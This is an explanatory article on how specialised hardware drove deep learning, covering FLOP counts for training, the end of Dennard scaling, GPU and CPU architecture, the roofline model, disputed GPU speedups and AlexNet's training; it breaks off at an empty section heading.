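# Specialised hardware and the rise of deep learning: GPUs, TPUs, FPGAs and the role of compute in AI progress

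## What does a neural network ask of a computer?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. What it computes depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a program sets by working through examples. Researchers ran neural networks on ordinary processors for decades. Between 2009 and 2017 they moved the networks first to graphics processors and then to chips designed for the purpose. Computing power, or compute, has since become the largest cost in the field. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies with a known breakdown, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*,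 an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026.

Most of that computing consists of one kind of arithmetic, simple enough to do by hand.

### One layer by hand

Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2022), in *Ten Years after ImageNet*, write a layer of a network as σ(Wx). Here x is the list of input numbers, W is a grid of weights (a matrix), and σ is a simple function that acts on each result separately. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. It has six weights, three for each output. To get an output, multiply each input by its weight and add up the products, then apply σ. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For the input (2, 1, 3):

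| Output | Weights | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −1, 2 | 1×2 − 1×1 + 2×3 = 7 | 7 |
| Second | 0, 3, −2 | 0×2 + 3×1 − 2×3 = −3 | 0 |

The weighted sums are a matrix multiplication. The function σ adds almost no computation, but it is necessary because two matrix multiplications in a row equal a single one with a different matrix. Without σ, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer can.

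With the same six weights, a second example, (0, 2, 1), gives 0 and 4. If the two examples are set side by side as columns, the job is to multiply one matrix by another. Programmers group examples into a batch like this so that the computer can fetch each weight once and use it many times. None of the four results depends on any other, so four arithmetic units could work them out at the same time. Layers in real networks differ from this one mainly in size. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights.

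### Training and inference

Inference means using a trained network. The weights stay fixed, and the data goes through the layers once, from first to last, in a forward pass.

Training is the search for good weights, and it takes more work. Suppose the layer gave 7 and 0 for the input (2, 1, 3), but the right answer was 6 and 0. The first output is too high by 1. The gradient is how fast the error, measured here as half the squared difference, rises as each weight rises. Each weight in the first row affected the first output in proportion to its input, so the gradient for the three weights is 2, 1 and 3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves every weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the row 1, −1, 2 becomes 0.9, −1.05, 1.85, and the same input now gives a first output of 6.3.

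In a deep network, this layer's inputs are the outputs of the previous layer, whose weights also contributed to the error. The computer therefore also multiplies the output errors by this layer's weights to find how much each input contributed to the error. In the example this gives 1, −1 and 2, which become the error signal for the previous layer. The calculation continues from the last layer back to the first, so engineers call it the backward pass. Because the gradients depend on each layer's inputs, the computer has to keep those inputs in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer.

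### Counting the operations

The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. In the small layer, each of the six weights requires one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 12 FLOP per example. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the general rule that a layer with n inputs and m outputs requires about 2nm FLOP, or twice its number of weights. A forward pass through a whole network with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per example.

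Going back, each layer needs two multiplications of that same size, one for the gradients of its weights and one for the error signal to its inputs. That makes 4N. Training therefore costs about 6N FLOP per example, and for D examples the total training compute C is

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each example in their training data is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their usual training run took 250,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or 131 billion tokens in total. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. D counts every token processed, including repeats. Their collection of text held about 23 billion tokens, so a run of that length goes through it nearly six times.

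A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor, has a theoretical peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, though, and Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% of the peak for large language models. At that rate, one V100 would need about a year for the run just described. When a developer reports chip time but not the model's details, outsiders can estimate the total FLOP by multiplying the chip time by the assumed speed. OpenAI said that iGPT-L, a version of its Image GPT model, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, from which Epoch AI estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For the few models where Epoch AI could apply both methods, the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

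The rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND assumes that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. That ratio is typical, but Epoch AI derived a range from 1:1 to 3:1. The ratio is lower for the first layer, which skips one of the two backward multiplications because it has no earlier layer to send an error signal to. Updating the weights raises the ratio. This takes about as much computation as a forward pass if the program does it after every example, but adds almost nothing per example if the program does it once per large batch. Measurements on small test networks agreed with this range, but the algebra is better evidence because the measuring software miscounted some operations and the researchers had to correct for it.

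Transformers also compare the tokens of a text with one another, a step called attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues left this compute out because it was small for their models. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open model for writing code, derives the missing term. In a standard transformer, the ratio of attention compute to the 6N already counted is the length of the text divided by twelve times the width of the network. At a width of 8,192, attention takes as much compute as all the weights together once texts reach about 98,000 tokens.

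N also depends on which parameters are counted. A language model holds a table with a list of numbers for every word in its vocabulary, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues excluded such tables. The choice hardly matters in large models, but in the small networks of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the input and output vocabulary matrices make up 15% to 67% of all parameters. For the compute formula, that study leaves out the input table but counts the output matrix, which the computer has to multiply.

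The rule of two FLOP per parameter fails for convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, because a convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and uses the same weights at every position. For a layer that applies 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 weights, 2,000 weights in all, at 200 × 200 positions, the forward pass takes 2,000 × 40,000 × 2 = 160 million FLOP, while the rule would predict 4,000. (The example comes from Epoch AI's guide, which mistakenly gives a total of about 10¹² because its calculation squares the height and width of the image and leaves out the filter size.) For such networks, the safe method is to count the FLOP in the forward pass layer by layer, then multiply by three and by the number of examples. Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction because they send each token through only some of their parts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*,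 the method behind its database of models, counts only the parts in use.

### Four kinds of chip

Any programmable processor can do this arithmetic. A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor in every computer, built to finish each chain of instructions quickly. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, was developed to draw images and has many simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose circuits the owner can rewire after manufacture. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip whose circuits are fixed at manufacture for one kind of task.

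Processors differ in how much efficiency they give up for flexibility. A CPU must run programs whose next step depends on the result of the last one. To avoid waiting for that result, it guesses which path the program will take and starts work early. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) describes a modern core with up to 60 instructions in progress at once, about 15 of them branches, the points where a program can take different paths. To keep wasted work to 10%, the core must guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time. On a set of standard test programs, an Intel Core i7 discarded an average of 19% of its instructions. Matrix multiplication has no branches to guess, so the circuits that do the guessing are of no use to a neural network.

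An ASIC can leave them out, but it is of little use if the task changes. An FPGA can be rewired for the new task, but the switches that allow this take up space and slow the signals, so the same design runs better as an ASIC. A GPU runs programs, but it is efficient only when the program applies the same operation to many numbers. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in *AI Chips* (2020) that specialised chips run neural networks tens to thousands of times more efficiently than CPUs, but are worse at other work. The gain depends heavily on the chip and the task. Writers also use the labels differently. Hennessy and Patterson reserve "ASIC" for chips with a single function and would put Google's TPU, which runs programs, in the same class as GPUs, but most writing on AI calls the TPU an ASIC.

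### Why CPUs stopped getting much faster

For a long time this trade-off favoured the CPU, because buyers who wanted more speed could wait for faster CPUs. When growth was fastest, from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, CPU performance rose by about 52% a year on Hennessy and Patterson's figures, or tenfold in five and a half years. A specialised chip that took years to design would not have stayed ahead for long.

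Two trends lay behind this growth. The first was Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. In 1965 he predicted that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) in a given area would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The extra transistors would have been of limited use if each had also added heat. The second trend, described by Robert Dennard, was that transistors need proportionally less power as they shrink, so a chip of fixed size draws the same power however many it holds.

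The power of a switching circuit is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it moves per volt) times the voltage squared times the clock frequency (Horowitz, 2014). *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) describes a generation of chips as a 30% cut in the length and width of a transistor. The first column of figures below shows the effect of that cut under Dennard scaling. The second keeps the voltage constant and changes everything else as before.

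| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Transistors in the same area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power of the whole chip | × 1 | × 2 |

In the 2000s the voltage stopped falling. A transistor that switches at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as that voltage drops. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on The Shape of Code, a software researcher's blog, says chipmakers had trouble going below about 1 volt, and that an insulating layer inside the transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Meanwhile processors had reached about 100 watts, which according to Horowitz is roughly as much heat as a cheap heatsink and a fan quiet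 enough for an office can remove.

Growth in clock speeds slowed abruptly. Sutter (2004) pointed out in *The Free Lunch Is Over* that Intel's chips had passed 2 GHz in August 2001 and that the trend before 2003 implied 10 GHz by early 2005. At the time of writing, the fastest ran at 3.4 GHz, and Intel had just cancelled its 4 GHz model. Accounts date the end of Dennard scaling from the early 2000s to 2012, mostly because some use clock speed and others use power per unit of area, which worsened more slowly.

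Transistor counts kept rising, so from about 2004 manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors, or cores, on each chip. More cores speed up only programs whose work can be divided among them. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of a job has to run in sequence, P processors speed it up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/P). If 1% of the work has to run in sequence, 64 cores finish the job about 39 times as fast as one. On Hennessy and Patterson's test programs, performance growth fell to 23% a year, then 12%, and finally 3%. At 3% a year, a tenfold gain takes 78 years.

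Adding cores could not restore the old pace, even for highly parallel programs, because every active core draws power. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues modelled five generations of CPU-like and GPU-like chips running parallel test programs. They projected a 7.9-fold speedup on optimistic assumptions and 3.7-fold on conservative ones, compared with 32-fold if performance had doubled every generation. Up to half of the chip would have to be switched off to stay within its power budget. The test programs did not include neural networks, but the power limit applies to any workload. Further gains had to come from work that splits into many parts and from circuits that use less energy per operation.

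Neural networks fit the first of these conditions unusually well. Their layers have to run in order, and so do the steps of training, but the calculations within a layer are almost entirely independent. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer applied to a batch of 1,024 tokens produces about 4 million sums, none of which depends on another.

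## Why do graphics processors suit neural networks better than CPUs?

Video games require much the same kind of computation as neural networks. For each frame, the computer has to calculate the colours of about a million pixels, and it can calculate each one independently. Any single pixel can be slow to calculate, as long as the whole frame is ready on time. GPU designers could therefore accept slower individual calculations in order to do more of them at once.

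### Where the transistors go

*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel, 2010) lists most of the following figures. The two chips date from the years when researchers began moving neural networks to GPUs.

| | Intel Core i7-960 (CPU) | Nvidia GTX 280 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.7 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Processors | 4 cores | 30 multiprocessors with 8 arithmetic units each |
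| Clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 1.3 GHz |
| Peak speed, 32-bit numbers | 102 billion FLOP/s | 622 billion FLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 32 GB/s | 141 GB/s |
| Shared on-chip memory | 8 MB for all cores | 16 KB per multiprocessor |

The GPU's peak speed of 622 billion FLOP/s comes from *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, in which the blogger mrb corrects Lee and colleagues. They gave 311 or 933 billion FLOP/s, depending on which circuits a program can use. The corrected figure counts one multiplication and one addition per unit in every clock cycle, as the CPU's figure does.

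The GPU has twice as many transistors as the CPU and six times the peak speed. Each CPU core can apply an instruction to four numbers at once, so the CPU works on 16 numbers at a time and the GPU on 240. That is a fifteenfold difference, but the GPU's slower clock reduces its speed advantage to sixfold.

The CPU has so few arithmetic units because each core also contains the circuits that predict branches and reorder instructions. A GPU shares its control circuits among many arithmetic units. In the GTX 280, a multiprocessor fetches one instruction, and its eight units carry it out on 32 sets of data over four clock cycles. Nvidia calls each of the 32 calculations a thread and the group a warp. This design saves space on the chip but makes branches slow. If half the threads in a warp take one branch of a program and half take the other, the multiprocessor runs both branches in turn, with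 half the threads idle each time, as Nickolls, Buck and colleagues (2008) explain in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*. Matrix multiplication avoids the problem because every thread carries out the same operations.

CPUs and GPUs also differ in how they handle waits for memory. A number can take hundreds of clock cycles to arrive from the memory chips. A CPU avoids most of these waits with a cache, a fast on-chip store for recently used data, which takes up a large part of the chip. A GPU has little cache and fills the wait with other work. When one warp is waiting for data, the multiprocessor switches at once to another that is ready. Each multiprocessor in the GTX 280 can hold 32 warps. If one has to wait 400 cycles, and the other 31 each have four instructions ready that take four cycles apiece, those instructions supply 31 × 4 × 4 = 496 cycles of work, which is enough to fill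 the wait. This works only if the job can be split into enough parallel threads. A full GTX 280 holds 30,720 of them (30 multiprocessors × 32 warps × 32 threads).

Switching between threads hides delays, but it cannot help if the memory delivers too little data overall. Graphics cards therefore have wide, fast memory. The GTX 280 has over four times the CPU's bandwidth, but it reaches that speed only when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, so that the hardware can merge their requests. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) puts this bandwidth at about 100 GB/s, and that of the small shared memories on the chip at about 1,000 GB/s. A good GPU program copies data into the shared memories once and reuses it there as often as possible. Graphics memory was also limited, and the network's parameters had to fit in the GTX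 280's 1 GB.

### CUDA

Until 2006, programmers used the GPU through software made for drawing, so they had to express any other calculation as a graphics problem. Some managed it, but Nickolls and colleagues, most of whom worked at Nvidia, wrote that the difficulties "are legend".

Nvidia announced an alternative, CUDA, in November 2006, together with the GeForce 8800 gaming cards that could run it. Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) gave the cards' prices as $599 and $449. In February 2007 Nvidia released a public test version of CUDA, which let programmers write for the GPU in C, one of the most widely used programming languages.

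A CUDA programmer writes the code for a single thread. For a neural network layer, this could be a short function that computes one weighted sum. The program then launches one thread for each sum, perhaps 4 million in all, and each thread uses its own number to find the right weights and example. Programmers group threads into blocks, of up to 512 threads in the early versions, and the threads in a block can share data through the multiprocessor's fast memory. Blocks must be independent of one another, so the hardware can run them in any order and on any number of multiprocessors. The same program therefore works on a card with few multiprocessors and runs faster on one with more.

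Many researchers did not need to write even that much, because Nvidia supplied a library that included matrix multiplication. Raina and colleagues used such packages for the matrix operations in their networks.

### The roofline rule

How much of its peak speed a chip reaches depends on how often the program uses each piece of data it fetches. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a job performs per byte moved to or from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, who prefer the term operational intensity, gave a simple upper limit:

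attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The performance limit rises with intensity and then levels off, so its graph looks like a roof. A job on the slope is memory-bound, and more arithmetic units would not speed it up. A job under the flat part is compute-bound. One of the paper's examples is AMD's four-core Opteron, which had slightly more than four times the peak speed of its two-core predecessor but the same memory bandwidth. A program that did one operation per byte ran no faster on the new chip. The slope ends at 622 / 141 = 4.4 FLOP per byte for the GTX 280 and at 3.2 for the Core i7-960.

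To process one example through a layer with n inputs and n outputs, the computer multiplies an n × n matrix by a vector, which takes 2n² FLOP. It has to read n² weights, or 4n² bytes if each weight is a 32-bit (4-byte) number. The inputs and outputs add almost nothing. The intensity is therefore 2n² / 4n² = 0.5 FLOP per byte, however large the layer is. At this intensity, the GTX 280 can manage at most about 70 billion FLOP/s, or about 11% of its peak speed.

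With n examples at once, the job becomes multiplying two n × n matrices. This takes 2n³ FLOP and moves 12n² bytes, because two matrices are read and one is written. The intensity is now 2n³ / 12n² = n/6, or 683 FLOP per byte for n = 4,096.

A real batch usually lies between these extremes. If the number of examples B is much smaller than n, the weights still account for most of the traffic, and the intensity is about B/2. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096, the roofline limits are:

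| Examples in the batch | FLOP per byte | CPU limit (billion FLOP/s) | GPU limit (billion FLOP/s) | GPU's share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16 | 70 | 11% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 64 | 281 | 45% |
| 16 | 7.9 | 102 | 622 | 100% |
| 192 | 88 | 102 | 622 | 100% |

Processing examples in batches of 16 instead of one at a time makes the GPU nearly nine times as fast, but its speed rises only from 4.4 to 6.1 times the CPU's because batching speeds up the CPU too.

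These intensities require loading each number from memory only once. The weights of this layer occupy 67 MB, far more than either chip could hold, so programs work on the matrices in small square tiles. Two tiles of 32 × 32 numbers occupy 8 KB, half of a multiprocessor's shared memory. Multiplying them takes 65,536 FLOP, or 8 per byte loaded. That is much less than 683 but still nearly twice what the GTX 280 needs to be compute-bound.

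Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth since the GTX 280, which needed a batch of about nine examples before bandwidth stopped limiting its speed. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind researchers' online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates a minimum of 298 tokens for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

### Seventy times faster?

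Raina and colleagues at Stanford wanted to train much larger deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learned from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The published examples they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and their target was 100 million. Training a network that large on a CPU would have taken several weeks.

In their training method, a batch of examples goes forward through a layer, back to the inputs and forward again. The program then adjusts the weights according to the difference between the original data and the network's reconstruction of it. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication. Because the link between a computer's main memory and its graphics card is slow, the team kept the weights on the card throughout and sent it the training images in large chunks.

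They compared a GTX 280 with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU that ran the faster of two highly optimised matrix libraries. The table shows the time for a million examples in batches of 192. The last two columns give rates calculated from these times, assuming 10 FLOP per weight for each example, with two for each of the three passes and four for the adjustment.

| Layer | Weights | CPU time | GPU time | Speedup | CPU rate (billion FLOP/s) | GPU rate (billion FLOP/s) |
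|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 s | 39 s | 12.9 | 12 | 153 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 | 14 | 228 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 | 3.9 | 268 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 | 3.6 | 261 |

For the largest layer, the GPU took 29 minutes and the CPU almost 35 hours. The team put the training time for a four-layer network of about 100 million parameters at around a day.

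Raina and colleagues attributed the higher speedups on large layers to the GPU's efficiency with large matrices, but the processing rates suggest that this was the smaller factor. From the second layer to the third, the GPU's speed rose by 18%, while the CPU's fell by almost three quarters. Memory bandwidth should not have caused the CPU's drop, because with batches of 192 these layers require nearly 90 FLOP per byte. The paper does not explain the drop, which may have come from the software or the particular machine. If the CPU had kept up its 14 billion FLOP/s on the largest layer, the speedup would have been about 19 instead of 73.

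The GPU did less well on locally connected networks, where each group of outputs depends on only one patch of the image. The team timed two of these networks. The larger had 54 million parameters, split into 484 small matrices, one per patch. The GPU was 9.4 times faster than the dual-core CPU on the smaller network and 10.1 times faster on the larger. By the same count of operations, the GPU's rate on the larger network fell to about 83 billion FLOP/s, a third of what it reached on the large layers, while the CPU's rose to about 8 billion. Small matrices give a GPU fewer independent sums per operation and less chance to reuse data.

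The paper also tested sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks. The GPU was 5 to 15 times faster than the CPU, but it ran a new algorithm that the team had designed for parallel hardware, while the CPU ran older Matlab code. The speedup therefore reflects differences in the algorithm and the programming as well as the chip.

Other results from the time had weaker baselines. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported that a GTX 285 trained convolutional networks 95 to 115 times faster than a Core i7. On one of their largest networks, the GPU took 34 milliseconds per image and the CPU took 3.75 seconds, a speedup of about 110. Their GPU program was carefully written and used each pixel 128 times once it was on the chip, but their CPU program ran as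 a single thread and so used only one of the processor's four cores. Lee and colleagues found that using all four cores made most of their own programs three to four times faster. A similar gain here would reduce the speedup from 110 to roughly 30.

### Intel's answer

Nvidia (2006) promised speeds "up to 100 times faster than traditional approaches" when it announced CUDA. Lee and colleagues tested such claims on 14 kernels, the small routines at the core of larger programs. They tuned most of the kernels for each chip and used the best available code for the rest. On average, the GTX 280 was 2.5 times as fast as the Core i7-960.

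The Intel team gave two main reasons for the larger GPU speedups reported in earlier studies. Some studies had compared a powerful GPU with a laptop CPU, and many had compared optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code. In one published result, for a simulation of fluid flow, the GPU was 114 times faster. After the team divided the CPU's work among threads, rearranged the data in memory and used instructions that handle four numbers at once, the GPU was 5 times faster.

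The average covers very different jobs:

| Kernel | GPU speed relative to CPU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | about 15 | The GPU has a special circuit for looking up image textures |
| Adding a multiple of one list to another | 5.3 | Memory bandwidth |
| Dense matrix multiplication | 3.9 | Arithmetic |
| Convolution | 2.8 | Arithmetic |
| Sorting | 0.8 | The CPU's large cache |
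| Physics constraint solver | 0.5 | Threads often have to wait for one another |

Neural networks consist mainly of dense matrix multiplication and convolution, so the GPU's leads of 3.9 times on the first and 2.8 times on the second matter more for them than its overall average lead of 2.5 times. That average is a geometric mean, and the ordinary average of the 14 ratios is 3.6. On matrix multiplication, the CPU reached 94 billion FLOP/s, or 92% of its peak, and the GPU reached 364 billion, or 59%. Under the roofline limits, the GPU could have led by 6.1 times.

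The study drew immediate criticism. As mrb pointed out, Intel sold CPUs and had no competitive GPU of its own because its Larrabee project was late. MojoKid (2010), in *Intel, NVIDIA Take Shots At CPU vs. GPU Performance*, suggested that Intel's recent decision to aim Larrabee at scientific computing might explain the study's timing. This commercial interest is a reason to check the study's choices, and the choice of hardware clearly favoured Intel. The study compared a GPU released in June 2008 with a CPU released in October 2009, according to bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010). By the time of the paper, Nvidia had a newer generation, Fermi, on which researchers later trained AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network.

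De Maesschalck (2010) reported in *Intel* that Andy Keane, who ran Nvidia's GPU computing business, also suspected Intel had run the GPU code without optimising it. This objection is weak for matrix multiplication, because Lee and colleagues used Nvidia's own library. They also left out the time needed to move data to and from the card. This favours the GPU, but it is reasonable for a neural network because the weights stay on the card and Scherer and Behnke found the transfer time negligible.

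mrb's correction of the peak speed does not affect the comparison either, because the comparison rests on measured times. The correction does remove an oddity in the paper, where the GPU multiplied matrices at 364 billion FLOP/s, faster than the lower of its two listed peak speeds.

### The size of the advantage

For large dense layers, a GPU of 2008 was about four times as fast as a good CPU when experts had tuned the software for both, and at most about six times as fast in theory. The speedups from Stanford and Bonn were much larger because they were measured against what a CPU delivered in an actual research project, which was often a small fraction of its peak. Raina and colleagues got about 260 billion FLOP/s from their card for a whole training step. This was less than three times the 94 billion that Intel's engineers got from a newer, four-core CPU for multiplication alone, but more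 than 70 times what Raina's team got from its own CPU on the same layer. The second comparison was often more relevant to a researcher choosing a machine.

GPUs also had a price advantage, though nobody in this dispute measured performance per dollar directly. The Core i7-960 cost $570, according to mrb, and AnandTech gave the launch price of the GTX 260, a slightly reduced version of the GTX 280, as $400. So a gaming card several times as fast cost about as much as the CPU, or less. The blog post claims a much larger advantage, a factor of 16 in performance per dollar. It multiplies Intel's average speedup of 2.5 by 4.37, the ratio of peak speed between AMD's newer HD 5870 and the GTX 280, then divides by the ratio of the AMD card's $390 price to the CPU's. This assumes that every program speeds up in proportion to peak FLOP/s, which the roofline rule contradicts for memory-bound work. The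 AMD card also could not run CUDA.

A graphics card needs a computer with a CPU to run it, and a comparison of chip prices leaves out the price of that computer. But most laboratories already had one, so they only had to pay for the card.

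## Did GPUs cause the breakthrough of 2012?

In the autumn of 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, an annual test of how well programs recognise objects in photographs. A graduate student had trained it on two gaming GPUs, and its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years, nearly all of computer vision had switched to neural networks. Researchers had been running neural networks on GPUs since 2004, and by 2012 they also had far more labelled images and better training methods, although AlexNet is usually cited as evidence that GPUs made deep learning work.

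### Earlier networks on graphics cards

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to speed up a program that detects text. They processed many inputs together as a matrix multiplication, which made the program about 20 times faster. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, found a way to use matrix multiplication for convolutional networks too. Their method copies the patch of pixels under each position of a filter into its own row of a large matrix, and one multiplication then applies every filter at every position. With 5 × 5 filters, most pixels end up in 25 rows. The copies take a lot of memory, but the method replaces an awkward calculation with one that existing libraries did well. It also sped up CPU programs, and the GPU version was only about four times as fast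 as an equivalent CPU program.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether faster hardware could improve results as well as save time. Deep networks had a poor reputation at the time because the error signal tends to shrink exponentially as it passes back through the layers, and because they had done no better than shallow networks in published experiments. The Swiss team suspected that deep networks might only need longer training. It trained the simplest kind, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, on a GTX 280 GPU using backpropagation, a decades-old method. The task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

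| Hidden layers | Weights | GPU hours | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 | 0.44% |

The best earlier error rates were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated methods. The new network made four or five fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits, which could easily be luck. The experiment is therefore good evidence that plain training could match the best methods, but weaker evidence that it beat them. The team measured the forward and backward passes as 40 times faster on the GPU than on the CPU. At that ratio, the best network would have taken about six months to train on the CPU instead of five days.

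The extra speed also made up for a shortage of data. Before each pass, the program slightly rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 digits, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Both the deformations and backpropagation were already known. The team concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though it expected future progress to come from a combination of both.

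A year later the same group turned to convolutional networks. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues report that one pass through the training data took their largest networks 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU. They used the time they saved to train 250 networks, in four variants, on NORB, a set of photographs of toys and other small objects. At five passes each, this comes to about 25 days of GPU time, or roughly a week on their four cards. A single CPU at a sixtieth of the speed would have needed four years.

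The repetition mattered because the results were noisy. Networks with identical designs but different random starting weights had error rates from 1.72% to 3.69%. The best published result was 2.87%, so a researcher who could do only one run might have concluded that the design was a clear advance or a clear failure. The best variant averaged 2.53% over 100 runs.

From 2011 the group's networks won four image-recognition contests. Most computer vision researchers carried on as before.

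### AlexNet

In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data. He persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet, with their professor Geoffrey Hinton as principal investigator. Krizhevsky had already written a CUDA program for convolutional networks and used it on a collection of very small images. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), Krizhevsky extended the program to run on multiple GPUs and trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. He spent the next year adjusting its settings and retraining it.

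The team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network with 60 million parameters and eight layers, five convolutional and three fully connected. The network was too big for the 3 GB of memory on one GTX 580, a card that sold for about $500 at launch, so Krizhevsky put half on each of two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and made 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled photographs.

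The contest counts an answer as wrong if the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. By that measure the results were:

| Entry | Error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| Seven networks, averaged (the winning entry) | 15.3% |
| Runner-up | 26.2% |

Comparing the winning entry's 15.3% error rate with the runner-up's 26.2% slightly overstates what a week of training on two GPUs achieved, because the winning entry averaged seven networks. Two of them had first been trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images, and the other five each needed a separate training run. Even so, a single network beat the runner-up by eight percentage points, although the runner-up had also averaged several classifiers.

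### The same network on a CPU

AlexNet's first layer has 290,400 outputs, each a weighted sum of 363 inputs, which makes 105 million multiplications. All eight layers together make 724 million, or 1.45 billion FLOP for a forward pass. Training takes three times as much, except that the first layer doesn't have to compute an error signal for an earlier layer. Over 90 passes through 1.2 million images, the total is about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two cards together therefore averaged about 0.95 trillion FLOP/s, or 30% of their theoretical peak. In workshop slides with the same title as the paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) put the number of connections at 630 million, which would lower the total to 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

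Intel's engineers had reached 94 billion FLOP/s for matrix multiplication on a four-core CPU. At roughly that rate, 10¹¹ FLOP/s, an expertly programmed CPU would have trained AlexNet in 4.5 million seconds, a little over seven weeks. The CPU in the Stanford experiments of 2009 ran at 3.6 to 14 billion FLOP/s, which would have taken one to four years.

If the Toronto group had known the right design in advance, seven weeks on one well-programmed CPU would have been enough to train a network that could win. But they had to find the design by trial. In a year, Krizhevsky's two GPUs could complete about 66 training runs of five and a half days each, while the CPU could have completed only seven.

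Ten CPUs side by side could have completed as many runs, but each run would still have taken seven weeks. Much of the work was also sequential. Krizhevsky set the step size by hand and divided it by ten whenever the error on held-out images stopped falling. He also made many small design choices whose value nobody could have calculated beforehand. For example, rescaling each output according to its neighbours cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, and overlapping the regions that the network summarises cut it by 0.3.

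Slow training had probably held back more than one laboratory. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues suspected that researchers had been shrinking their models and datasets to keep training times practical, and that this was partly why their networks learned only simple features such as edges. Le's team, mostly at Google, worked around the problem another way.

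### A thousand machines or three

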